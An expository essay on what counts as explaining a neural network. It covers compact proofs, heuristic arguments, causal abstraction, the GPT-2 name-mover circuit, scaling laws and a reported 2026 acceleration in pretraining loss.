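Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. These verdicts on the trace are sensible, but it is less clear why the missing virtues matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. That is a good reason to want simplicity in a theory of planets, when we don't know whether the theory is true. We already know that the trace is true, so its flaw must be something other than a lower chance of being true.

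They also give the virtues mathematical definitions, which don't always match the descriptions. "Co-explanation", a relative of unification, is meant to measure how well an explanation accounts for several observations together. It compares the probability that the explanation gives to all the observations jointly with the product of their separate probabilities:

log [P(x₁, x₂, …) / (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …)]

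Suppose an explanation implies that two outputs will be the same, but gives "both yes" and "both no" equal chances. If both are "yes", their joint probability is ½ and the product of their separate probabilities is ¼. The ratio is 2, so the explanation gets a positive score. But an explanation that predicts every output with certainty has a ratio of 1, so its score is the logarithm of 1, which is zero. "It outputs the larger of the two numbers" is a perfect explanation of this kind for our small network, and it scores no better than a list of 4,096 separate traces.

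Researchers need a way to choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two teams that studied networks trained on the same algebraic task and described incompatible mechanisms, though each description seemed valid.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to compare such explanations is to see what they help us prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a method that works like this:

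1. Choose something to prove, such as that the network gives the right answer for at least a fraction b of all possible inputs.
2. Use the explanation to design a calculation that takes the weights and produces a value for b, preferably in far fewer steps than running the network on every input.
3. Prove that, whatever the weights are, this calculation never produces a value higher than the true accuracy. To make sure of this, the calculation assumes that any part of the network the explanation leaves out does as much damage as it could.
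4. Run the calculation on the actual weights. The general proof and the record of this run together prove that the network is at least that accurate.
5. Score the result by the length of the proof, measured in arithmetic operations, and by its tightness, which is b divided by the true accuracy.

The brute-force proof for our small network consists of 64 × 64 = 4,096 traces. But if we know how the network works, we need only two cases. When a is larger than b, the output is (a − b) + b = a, and otherwise it is 0 + b = b, so the network is always right. Suppose training left one weight slightly off, so that the output is 1.005h + b, rounded to the nearest whole number. The proof then needs only one more line to cover every input. Since h is never more than 63, the error is never more than 0.315, which is too small to affect the rounding.

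A mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee, such as a proof that the network is right at least 2% of the time. The guarantee is still true, because step 3 holds for all possible weights.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers, the type of network used for language models. They trained each from a different random start to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. Each had a single attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the input. The researchers found that the head draws about 3.4 times as much information from a number as from the number one below it. Given 10, 15, 20 and 21, it draws about 77% from 21, 23% from 20 and almost nothing from the others. It then copies this information to the output, where 21 gets the highest score.

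They devised 102 proof strategies, which used this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the range:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how the head attends and copies | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof checks only certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers in each. If the network is right on these, it must also be right on the more varied inputs related to them. The shortest proof also uses the fact that the head draws little from numbers well below the largest. It assumes that each of these smaller numbers harms the result as much as the worst of them could, which avoids checking them one by one.

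Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network. Some of their other short proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number, which is very nearly true. Even among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks where this was closer to the truth. We would hope for this pattern in a measure of how good an explanation is.

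The measure also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. When Gross and colleagues left out one algebraic trick, the guarantee fell from 70% to 35%, although the proof was about as long. The trick works because some parts of the network's calculation barely vary, but a researcher could know this without thinking of the trick. Because the measure gives two scores, the guarantee and the proof's length, we also can't always say which of two proofs reflects the better explanation. For example, it isn't obvious whether guaranteeing 95% in 34 million steps is better than guaranteeing 70% in 2 million.

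The brute-force proof and the short ones are all deductions, so deduction can't explain why the short ones are more illuminating. Their brevity is closer to what Friedman and Kitcher had in mind. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, a zip file is also a shorter version of the original, and compressing a document doesn't generally help us understand it. The short proofs seem to explain because they use facts about *how* the network finds the largest number, and those facts also make the proofs short.

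### When small errors add up

In our small network, one weight was slightly off and we could easily allow for it, but in a larger network nearly every part departs a little from any simple description. The head's attention pattern, for example, comes from multiplying several tables of weights. Gross and colleagues could simplify the final product with only a small error, but when they simplified each table separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

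Another problem is that researchers have had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how they could, in principle, automate this with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second, simpler network trained to represent the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of a few features from a fixed list. Ideally, each feature has a meaning, such as that a word names the main object in a sentence.

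The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. If the description was off by at most ε in the last layer, and the next layer can magnify differences by at most a factor K, then the new error is at most

Kε + δ

where δ is whatever error the new layer adds. Suppose K is 3 and δ is 0.1 in every layer. The limit on the error is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four. Language models have dozens of layers, so it is important to keep δ small.

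Part of δ comes from treating features one at a time when several affect the same unit together. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions. They tested these crosscoders on a small language model that writes simple stories, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit for each piece of text. In the layer they examined most closely, this preserved about 60% of the performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The method gives a meaningful guarantee for a single layer of this kind, but not for the whole model.

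The same paper reports some progress on the kind of algebraic task that had produced two incompatible explanations. A more detailed account of how networks perform such tasks gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

### Presuming independence

Small errors are hard to handle in a proof because the proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. At worst they add up to 1, which would make an answer rounded to the nearest whole number wrong. But if the signs are independent, like coin tosses, the total will typically be about 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is less than one in a million.

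In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to make this kind of reasoning, which they call a heuristic argument, rigorous. A heuristic argument proceeds like a proof, except that it assumes two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them. Under that assumption, we can estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages.

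Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, roughly one number in ten is prime. If we presume that whether x is prime has nothing to do with whether x + 2 is, both will be prime about one time in a hundred, so we should expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are actually four, so the estimate is rough, but the calculation takes only one line. By the same reasoning, we should also expect about one pair of primes that differ by 1. We have to revise that estimate to zero once someone points out that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

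Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can always be overturned by a further argument. Christiano and colleagues therefore hope to find a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes a claim and any number of arguments about it and gives a best estimate. They list properties it should have, such as not changing its estimate when given an irrelevant argument, but they know of no procedure that has them all. ARC later tried to define what it means for an estimator's errors to be unpredictable, but the definition had problems even in simple cases, and ARC abandoned it without finding a replacement.

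Researchers have had more success with particular calculations. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies networks with many units in each layer and random weights. It estimates their average error without running them on any sample inputs, and shows that this takes substantially less computation than sampling. But these networks are untrained, and training presumably creates many of the connections that a presumption of independence would miss.

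Heuristic arguments resemble Hempel's inductive-statistical explanations, since both make a conclusion probable and further information can undermine both. But Hempel required the statistical laws in an explanation to be true, whereas in a heuristic argument we presume independence when we know of no connection. If the 100 errors are independent, their independence helps to explain why the total is small, while our failure to notice a connection explains only why we expected it to be small.

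### Arguments nobody can follow

ARC hopes to use such arguments to verify that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC says it wants a mathematical "explanation", not one in natural language. The argument for a large network could be enormous, and perhaps only a computer could check it.

Philosophers disagree about whether that would matter. Craver thinks some phenomena may have explanations too complex for anyone to grasp, and Erasmus and colleagues would say that the argument explains even if nobody understands it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope the question won't arise. They conjecture that people can understand the general methods networks learn, given the right explanation, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed otherwise. They expect a good explanation to grow more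 slowly than the number of weights and not at all with the number of inputs, and a collection of traces meets neither condition.

They also point out that an argument can convince people without explaining anything. Their example is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls that look identical to her are different colours. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or not, and shows them to you again, and you tell her whether she swapped them. If you were guessing, the chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. So if you manage it, she should believe you, but she still has no idea why the balls look different to you. She followed every step, so the argument's failure to explain has nothing to do with its difficulty.

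An argument can also be too long to read and still explain something. Nobody will read the 34 million operations in the middle proof about the largest of four numbers. But people can read the general part, which shows why checking the simple inputs is enough, and leave the sums to a computer. Most of what we learn about the network from the proof comes from the general part.

An argument is harder to judge if we can't follow any part of it. It might show that the output depends on a few features of the network, and how the output would change if those features did. It would then be odd to deny that it was an explanation merely because we weren't clever enough to read it. But we would need some way to tell that it showed this. A computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones, but that isn't enough. The argument that salt dissolved because a witch had touched it with her wand would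 pass the same check, although the wand made no difference to whether the salt dissolved.

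## Must explanations of a neural network be causal?

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a chatbot refuses certain requests. She records the numbers that one of its layers produces for a few thousand requests and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the chatbot will refuse. Even if the probe is right 95% of the time, what happens in that layer may not cause the refusals, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. An earlier layer might have picked out the dangerous requests and sent the result along two routes, one to the output and one to the layer she is studying, where it has no further effect.

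Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between the information we can decode from a network's activity and the information the rest of the network uses. The two often differ. Language models carry grammatical information that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much that information affects what the model does. Similarly, researchers can use activity in much of the brain's visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object.

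Woodward would test whether a barometer reading causes a storm by intervening on the barometer and seeing whether the weather changes. The same test works for a neural network, where researchers can change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. The main argument that explanations of networks must be causal rests on this test.

### Mary, John and 144 attention heads

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how it does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model gives every possible next word a score, and over many sentences of this kind, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. A gap of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as the wrong one.

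The model has 144 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. To find out which ones matter, Wang and colleagues knocked heads out, replacing a head's output with its average output on similar sentences that mention three different people. Later layers still received a typical output from the head, but it carried no information about which name had occurred twice. They found a circuit of 26 heads. When they knocked out everything else, the gap was still 87% of its original size, or about 3.1. On their account, some of these heads register that "John" has occurred before, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a group they call name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

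Removing the model's name movers shrank the gap by only about 5%, because other heads, which normally contribute little, began copying the name instead. These heads were a backup, like the sultan's mother, who stood ready with a second cannonball. A small effect from removing a component therefore doesn't show that the component was doing nothing.

A large effect can also mislead. In an example from Hu and colleagues, zebra finches stop singing at once if experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song returns after a while. The sudden silencing disturbs regions downstream, so the loss of song doesn't show that the silenced region produces the song. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which a knockout can reveal, from its causal role. To establish the role, researchers should state what operation they think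 the component performs and work out which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

These experiments are cleaner interventions than any drug trial because the experimenter can overwrite one number and leave everything computed before it exactly as it was. Hu and colleagues note, however, that different replacements can give different results.

### Two models of one network

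Wang and colleagues' explanation of how GPT-2 handles names is a simplified causal model of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Atticus Geiger and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise standard for judging such models. A causal model consists of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. An intervention on a variable is represented by replacing its equation with a fixed value. A simpler model is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its variables with parts of the network so that corresponding interventions always have corresponding results.

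The small network that finds the larger of two whole numbers shows what this adds. Its output is h + b, where h is a − b or zero, whichever is larger. Here are two simple models of it:

- The difference model has a variable for how far a exceeds b, which is zero if it doesn't. The output is b plus this difference.
- The choice model has a variable for whether a is larger than b. If it is, the output is a, and otherwise the output is b.

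Both models give the right answer for all 4,096 inputs, so nobody could tell which is correct by watching the network run. Suppose we run the network on 7 and 4, where h is 3, and then on 10 and 20 with h replaced by the 3 from the first run. The output is 3 + 20 = 23. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention.

The difference model correctly predicts 23. For the choice model, the corresponding change is to carry over "yes, the first number is larger" to the second run, which incorrectly predicts 10. Over all 16.8 million ordered pairs of runs, the difference model matches the network every time and the choice model matches it about 51% of the time.

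Probing would not have revealed the mistake. Since h is above zero exactly when a is larger, a probe that read h could perfectly predict whether a is larger than b, even though the network doesn't use that information as the choice model describes.

In a large network, a variable is usually spread over many units, so researchers need a map that specifies which combination of activity corresponds to it. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction becomes too easy to establish if this map can be as complicated as we like. If a layer preserves enough information to recover the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map could recover that input and compute the value that any chosen algorithm would have stored at that stage. The map would then be doing the computation that we attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues prove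 that, under fairly general assumptions, such maps can match any network with any algorithm. Their maps also got a perfect score for matching an algorithm for the task with Mary and John to language models with random weights, which couldn't perform the task.

The proof doesn't make the choice model fit our small network, because the network retains no information about a when b is larger. But large networks may discard much less. The usual defence is to allow only simple maps, such as treating each variable as a single direction in a layer's activity. That is a substantial assumption about how networks store information, and interchange interventions alone can't establish it. Causal abstraction therefore needs sensible variables from somewhere else, which was also Franklin-Hall's complaint about Woodward's theory.

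### Does every claim about a network need causal support?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort claims into three levels. The probe at the start of this section supports a claim at the first level, association, because it shows that we can decode refusal from a certain layer. The second level concerns interventions, so if overwriting the layer's activity makes the chatbot refuse more often, we have evidence about the effect of that change on the requests we tried. We still don't know that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will persist when people try new ways to get round refusal. The third level covers counterfactuals about single cases, such as the claim that a particular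 change would have made the chatbot refuse a request it answered.

Their examples include sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Such a description may be economical, but others may be equally so. Researchers often have a computer label each feature and then check whether the label predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that labels can score well on this test even when the underlying structure is random. No method can separate two concepts that always vary together. If every cheerful text in the data is about holidays, we cannot tell from the data whether a feature responds to cheerfulness or to holidays.

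These are good warnings, but the third level, counterfactuals about single cases, is easier to test in a network than in a patient. Joshi and colleagues consider such counterfactuals largely unverifiable without a special kind of controlled data. That is true of patients, since we can't go back and withhold the drug. With a network, we can run the same request again with one number changed, and if the program involves no chance, the result is what would have happened. We can't simply test "What if the network had treated this request as harmful?", because we would first have to know which numbers amount to treating a request as harmful. The difficulty is in translating between the numbers and our concepts, as Sutter and colleagues also found.

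Karimi (2026) makes the bolder claim in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that researchers disagree about which methods of explaining AI are correct because they neglect the standard that would settle the matter, the true causal model of the system. Karimi proves that anyone with this model could accurately and completely answer six basic questions, including how a network turns inputs into outputs and why a decision would have been different for another input. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model.

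A more serious difficulty is that we already have a complete causal model of any network whose weights we can read, and it leaves people as puzzled as a complete derivation of the output does. The activities of the units are the model's variables, and the weights give its equations. Adding that every step in the derivation is also a cause doesn't help. Karimi recognises that nobody can follow billions of variables, and calls for causal abstractions that group them into variables people can understand. But we can't tell from the causal facts alone which groupings to prefer. To choose, we need something like Strevens's procedure, which removes whatever made no difference, and perhaps some of the economy that Kitcher valued.

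Philosophers who emphasise mechanisms would say that the full list of causes lacks organisation. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to methods that explain a network piecemeal without showing how the whole works. They recommend the strategies that biologists use to discover how an organism's parts work together. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes such a strategy, in which researchers take the system apart, find out what each part does, and then explain how the parts jointly produce the behaviour.

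The last step needs its own experiments. In a study that Hu and colleagues describe, mice had to remember briefly which movement to make, and a region in each half of the brain was active while they waited. When experimenters briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side can apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned by studying either side alone.

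The mechanists seem to be right about questions like "How does GPT-2 pick the right name?" The answer describes the model's parts, what they do and how they affect one another, and it would be reckless to accept such an answer without testing it through interventions.

### Questions that mathematics answers

Some facts about networks call for a different kind of answer. In the 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, which in its simplest form has a single trainable unit. The unit multiplies its inputs by weights and answers "yes" if the total is above some threshold t. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and we want a "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. With weights u and v, we need:

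1. For inputs 0 and 0, "no": 0 ≤ t
2. For inputs 1 and 0, "yes": u > t
3. For inputs 0 and 1, "yes": v > t
4. For inputs 1 and 1, "no": u + v ≤ t

The second and third conditions imply that u + v is more than 2t. The first implies that 2t is at least t. So u + v is more than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so the unit will fail however long we train it.

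This looks much like the bridges of Königsberg. No record of failed training runs, however detailed, would show that the next run must fail too. The failure also depends on the network's architecture, which we could have changed. If we used a first layer of two units that calculate x − y and y − x and replace negative results with zero, the sum of their outputs would solve the problem. As with the bridges, Strevens's causal account works better for "Why did this run fail?" than for "Why can't one unit do it?"

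"The network" can mean simply a function from inputs to outputs. In that sense it has no inner parts, and "the larger of a and b" is the same function whether a network or a clerk works it out. Questions about what such a function can or can't be are mathematical. So is the question of why two networks with different weights always give the same outputs if one is the other with its units in a different order. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and none of them affects the output, because the order in which we add numbers doesn't change their sum.

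A running program, unlike a mathematical function, is a series of events in a computer. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory and causes a hospital's screen to show "dense" for a mammogram to which the function assigns a different grade, the particle, not the function, can explain the word on the screen.

Interchange interventions fall between the two. We can find out what happens when h is 3 by algebra or by overwriting the computer's memory, and if the machine is working properly, both give 23. This may be why Páez can regard talk of causes between units as a mere analogy while others run causal experiments on those units, without anyone disputing the results. But the algebra alone can't show that h explains the output and not the reverse, because "output = h + b" can be rearranged to give h as the output minus b. To show that, we need the order in which the running program computes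 them. If we overwrite the output in memory after the calculation, h stays the same.

### Laws that name no parts

Much of what engineers know about language models concerns quantities that describe the whole model rather than any particular part. The most important is the loss. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss over a large body of text measures how well the model predicts. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among e^1.94, or about 7, equally likely tokens, so the model's perplexity is about 7.

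Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and other trainable parameters, and D the number of tokens in the training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain however big the model and its training data became. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing power, a bigger model has to be trained on less text.

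DeepMind already had a large model called Gopher, and the formula implied that it was too big for the text it had seen:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations, 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

So Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, which was several times larger than any model they had used for the fit. It did better than Gopher on almost every test they tried, scoring over seven percentage points higher on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

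On Woodward's account, the formula explains why Chinchilla is better, since we can use it to work out how the loss would have differed with more parameters or more text. The explanation is also causal on that account, although it mentions no mechanism, because experimenters choose a model's size and train it rather than just observing that bigger models have lower losses. Salmon would probably have compared them to the sailors who knew that the tides follow the Moon. Someone who has only the formula doesn't know how extra parameters reduce the loss, but this is ignorance of *how* the cause works. Experimenters can still test whether size affects loss by varying it, whereas the sailors could not vary the Moon's position.

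Choosing the size of a model is an intervention only if nothing else that affects the loss changes along with it, and this is easy to get wrong. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, implied that with ten times as much computing power, the model should be about 5.5 times bigger and trained on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the discrepancy partly to the warm-up stage at the start of training, which Kaplan and colleagues had made too long for the smallest models. Changing the size therefore also changed how well the training procedure suited the model, so in Woodward's terms it affected the loss by a second route.

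The constants raise a further question. Galileo's law contains the number 4.9 because of the Earth's mass and radius, which it leaves out, and 0.34 presumably has some such source as well. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed one in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). Suppose that the data really vary in only d independent ways, however many numbers it takes to record them. With N parameters, a network can divide this d-dimensional space into about N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If it approximates the right answer by a flat surface within each region, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, which gives

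loss above the minimum ∝ N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.34 would then mean that d is about 12. Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea on artificial tasks whose dimension they could choose, and the exponents were roughly as predicted. Nobody knows whether text has a definite dimension in this sense. If it does, the explanation resembles the one that derives Kleiber's law from the three dimensions of an animal's body. It does not describe the parts of any network, but it is deeper than the formula because it also covers data for which the exponent would be different.

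*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats simple laws about large-scale quantities as one of the signs that a general theory of training is emerging. Physics offers an encouraging precedent, since the gas laws came before the kinetic theory. But the constants in a scaling law depend on the kind of network, the text and the training method, whereas Boyle's law has the same form and nearly the same constant for helium and nitrogen.

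### A break in the curve

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through the later stages of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI.

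Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

A scaling law with fixed constants would lead us to expect the opposite. Multiplying both Chinchilla's parameters and its training text by ten lowers the predicted loss by 0.12, from 1.94 to 1.81. Multiplying both by ten again lowers it by only 0.06. If a company increased its models and data by the same factor every year and changed nothing else, its progress would slow down.

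The graph doesn't show that the law is false, because it plots loss against time, and the law relates loss to parameters and text. OpenAI may have scaled up faster than before, in which case the formula could still hold exactly. It may also have found better methods. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company credits mainly long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly automation. So the methods and the scale probably changed together, and we can't tell from the graph how much each contributed, because nobody intervened on one while holding the other fixed.

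If better methods are responsible for much of the fall, we have learned something about the law's invariance, the range of changes under which it still holds. Haavelmo's relation between a car's accelerator and its speed failed once a mechanic had cleaned the spark plugs, and a new training method can upset the law in the same way. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes how improvements in design had already reduced the computing power that older models needed to reach a given performance. If a new method is always worth the same multiple of computing power, for example a doubling, the curve keeps its shape and moves down. But some methods help big models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives invented figures in which a method has the effect of multiplying computing power by 1.1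 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in one of 10²⁵. If this multiplier grows steadily between those sizes, it is proportional to about the 0.11th power of the computing power. The exponents of the law would then change too, and nobody could have predicted the new ones from the old curve.

The law can explain why one model has a lower loss than another trained in the same way, but it can't by itself explain the history of the field. Its range is limited, as is that of Hooke's law, which fails when we stretch a spring too far. The law about loss would fail within its range only if models of different sizes, trained by the same method, had losses that the formula could not fit.

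The size of the break is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the new pace range from about four to ten times the old one, depending on how one fits the trend. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample of code is small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change after GPT-4 in how its models divide text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the break. Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than in OpenAI's.

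A fall in a model's loss may accompany a new ability without explaining it. Pachocki recounts that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a base model with a loss of about 0.76, but thezvi objects that both the loss and the mathematics could have improved because everything was improving. In Kaplan's figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general ability. The later models went through much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This comes close to a controlled experiment, since ability rose a great deal while the loss hardly changed.

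The loss may still be relevant. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both lacked that extra training, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss (0.876) and the higher score (137). But loss measures how well a model predicts, and engineers can lower it only by changing the model or its training. Either change might improve the model's mathematics directly, just as a fall in atmospheric pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and changes the weather.
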